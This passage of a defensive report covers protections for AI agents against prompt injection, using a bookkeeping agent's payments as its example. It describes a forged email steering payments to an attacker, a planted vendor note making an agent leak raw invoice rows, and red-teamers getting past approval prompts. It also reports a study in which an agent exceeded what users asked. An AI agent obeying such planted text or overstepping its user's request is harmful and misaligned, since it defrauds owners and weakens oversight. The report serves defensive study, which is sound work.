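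Forged metadata was harder to stop. In a July 2026 benchmark by Choi and colleagues, Progent reduced the success rate of agent data injection on GPT-5.2 from 49.1% (53 of 108 attacks) to 22.2% (24 of 108). Benign utility fell from 86.5% to 81.4%. Of the defences they tested, only CaMeL's strict mode stopped more attacks, but it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks.

Progent blocked attacks when its rules restricted the argument the attacker had corrupted. But the owner's request to pay the week's invoices contains no account numbers. A model writing rules from that request can limit the agent to the bank transfer tool, but it has to leave the account number unrestricted or fill it in later from what the agent reads.

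Filling in a rule's details later creates a weakness that the solver can't detect. Suppose the first rule allows transfers to any account, and a forged email then leads the model to treat the attacker's account as a supplier's. The model might propose a rule that allows transfers only to that account. Because the new rule permits fewer calls than the old one, it takes effect without approval. Progent's guarantee that permissions never expand without approval still holds, but the money goes to the attacker. This scenario follows from the design, but Choi and colleagues do not report whether it explains any of the 24 successful attacks.

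Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result may loosen the rules during an update. The approval step should catch this if the approver recognises the problem.

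*Sapien* (2026) avoids both kinds of update by writing its policy once, before the agent starts work. Nothing the agent reads later can change the policy, but the policy also can't include facts the agent hasn't learned yet. For payments, a rule could instead require the account number to match the supplier list, which software would check when the agent tries to pay. ToolFence, described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, has similar rules that check where sensitive values come from and whether calls stay within a budget.

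### Checks that remember earlier steps

Checking each call separately can't detect split invoices, so the software needs to keep a running total. To detect other harmful sequences, it needs to store more than a total.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

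One monitor records what each file was made from and compares the effect of the agent's next action with the user's original restrictions. It was tested on agents running two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Without the monitor, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. With the monitor blocking suspicious or unclear actions, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks.

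The monitor's memory of earlier steps made most of the difference. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that were visible only across several steps, but just 16 when the researchers removed that memory. The monitor also needs a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the agent's activity, the monitor detected 51 of the 80, and the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell to 76.7%.

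### Fetching again, waiting and undoing

Fetching a fact again just before acting removes most of the delay between checking it and using it. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking a tool call again if its arguments change after a person has reviewed them.

Software can also expose a forged tool record by fetching the original data again. In the forged code review, for example, a program that downloaded the code again would have got the real version. It would still have had to test that code or show it to someone, since downloading it doesn't reveal whether it is safe.

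Delaying an action helps when evidence is likely to arrive later. If the firm waits a day before its first payment to a changed account, the real supplier has time to respond to a call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives a check options beyond allowing or denying an action, including pausing, deferring and rolling it back.

Some actions are easy to undo. Narasimha recommends that agents propose changes to a system's settings through pull requests, which let people review the changes and restore the old settings from the history. Sending a bank transfer or leaking a supplier list is much harder to undo, so the firm needs to check such actions before the agent takes them.

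### Confirmation through a separate channel

A phone call to the supplier is useful because a criminal who controls an email account doesn't usually control the supplier's phone. A colleague should call the number on file and enter the result in a field the agent can't edit. The payment software should read that field directly, so a forged record of a call can't replace a real one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who checked the code without the agent could have caught the forged review, but object that this defeats the purpose of automating the review. Their objection is convincing if the developer has to repeat every review, but much weaker for a bookkeeping firm that has to phone a few suppliers a year about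 new bank accounts.

A call can still fail if the supplier's phone number is out of date or a dishonest employee there confirms the false account. There don't seem to be measured success rates for this check on AI agents comparable to those for Progent, so the main argument for it is that controlling both channels is hard.

### Approval screens that show the real target

Existing approval prompts often repeat the agent's mistake, but a better approval screen can help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

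| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

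Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Reorganising those facts may have helped too, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

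Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be alert, and a finance manager who sees one fraud a year may do worse.

For a payment, the approval screen should show the account number the software is about to use alongside the number in the supplier list. Microsoft recommends building approval prompts from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description, and splitting compound actions so the reviewer sees each part. It also advises companies to watch for unusual numbers of approval requests, which may mean an attacker is trying to wear reviewers down.

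The agent should not decide when to ask for human approval. Microsoft's red team got past human approval partly by exploiting systems that did not guarantee the request would appear. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a more reliable trigger, in which software scans agent-written code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses before running them.

User reports suggest that bad prompts also lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

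### What two checks might achieve together

A firm could combine Progent with randomization, which let 28.7% of attacks through in the same benchmark. If the two defences failed independently, the share of attacks that got past both would be

0.222 × 0.287 = 0.064, or 6.4%

If every attack that beat Progent also beat randomization, adding randomization would leave the rate at 22.2%. Choi and colleagues tested the defences separately, so nobody knows where between these figures the combination would fall, or whether it would do better than either. These are also benchmark rates, which don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

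The 6.4% is probably too optimistic. Of the 108 attacks, 55 failed even without a defence, and these would presumably fail against both defences too. Suppose that all the attacks that beat either defence were among the other 53. Progent then let through 24 of the 53 and randomization 31. If the defences failed independently on those 53 attacks, the expected number to beat both would be

53 × (24/53) × (31/53) ≈ 14

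That is 13% of the original 108, about twice the first estimate.

There is also reason to expect that the two defences miss some of the same attacks. The attacks that survived randomization relied on fake items in lists. If the agent then reports a wrong total to its user, Progent can't help, because it checks tool calls and not the text of answers. A second check adds more protection when it fails for a different reason than the first. Confirming a changed account number by phone therefore complements either defence better than adding another program that reads the same email.

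### False alarms and tired reviewers

Fraud is rare, so most alerts from even an accurate check will be false alarms. Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 89.2% of violations and wrongly flagged 4.2% of legitimate actions. In their test, 95.5% of its alerts were correct, but half of the test cases were violations.

The bookkeeping firm handles 40 invoices a week. If one in 500 were fraudulent, a check with the same error rates would catch nearly all of the four or so frauds a year, but it would also raise almost 90 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 25 would be real. An exact comparison of account numbers should raise far fewer false alarms, because it flags an invoice only when the account number has changed.

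Sending every doubtful case to a person can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less careful as requests accumulate, and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe than one that asks less. This result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, but Anthropic and Perplexity have both called this problem, known as approval fatigue, a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

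People may not use standing rules to decide in advance what an agent can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

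The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The agent in this study overstepped without an attacker, but a manipulator could exploit the same habit of approving prompts. A firm that never wants its agent to accept account changes by email should set that rule to "never".

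### Keeping strict checks for costly actions

Rules also take work to write and maintain. On a second benchmark, Progent's automatically written rules reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and rules written by people reduced it to zero. But people have to update their rules whenever the firm adds a tool or changes how it works, and a rule they forget to update can block an honest supplier or let a fraud through. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically with high accuracy.

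Strict checks also reduce the independence that makes an agent useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends limits outside the model's reasoning and human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It warns that prompts people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight".

Some deployed products already vary their checks by risk. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that software decide whether to allow an action, deny it or send it for review, based partly on the action's value and whether it is reversible.

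The bookkeeping firm could divide its agent's work in a similar way:

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading email or looking up a supplier | A log, with no approval |
| Paying a listed supplier's usual account within the cumulative limit | Software compares the account number and the running total |
| Paying more than the limit | The finance manager approves the payment on a screen that software fills in |
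| Changing a supplier's account number | A colleague phones the supplier, and the first payment waits a day |

Most invoices would fall in the second row, so the agent could pay them without interrupting anyone.
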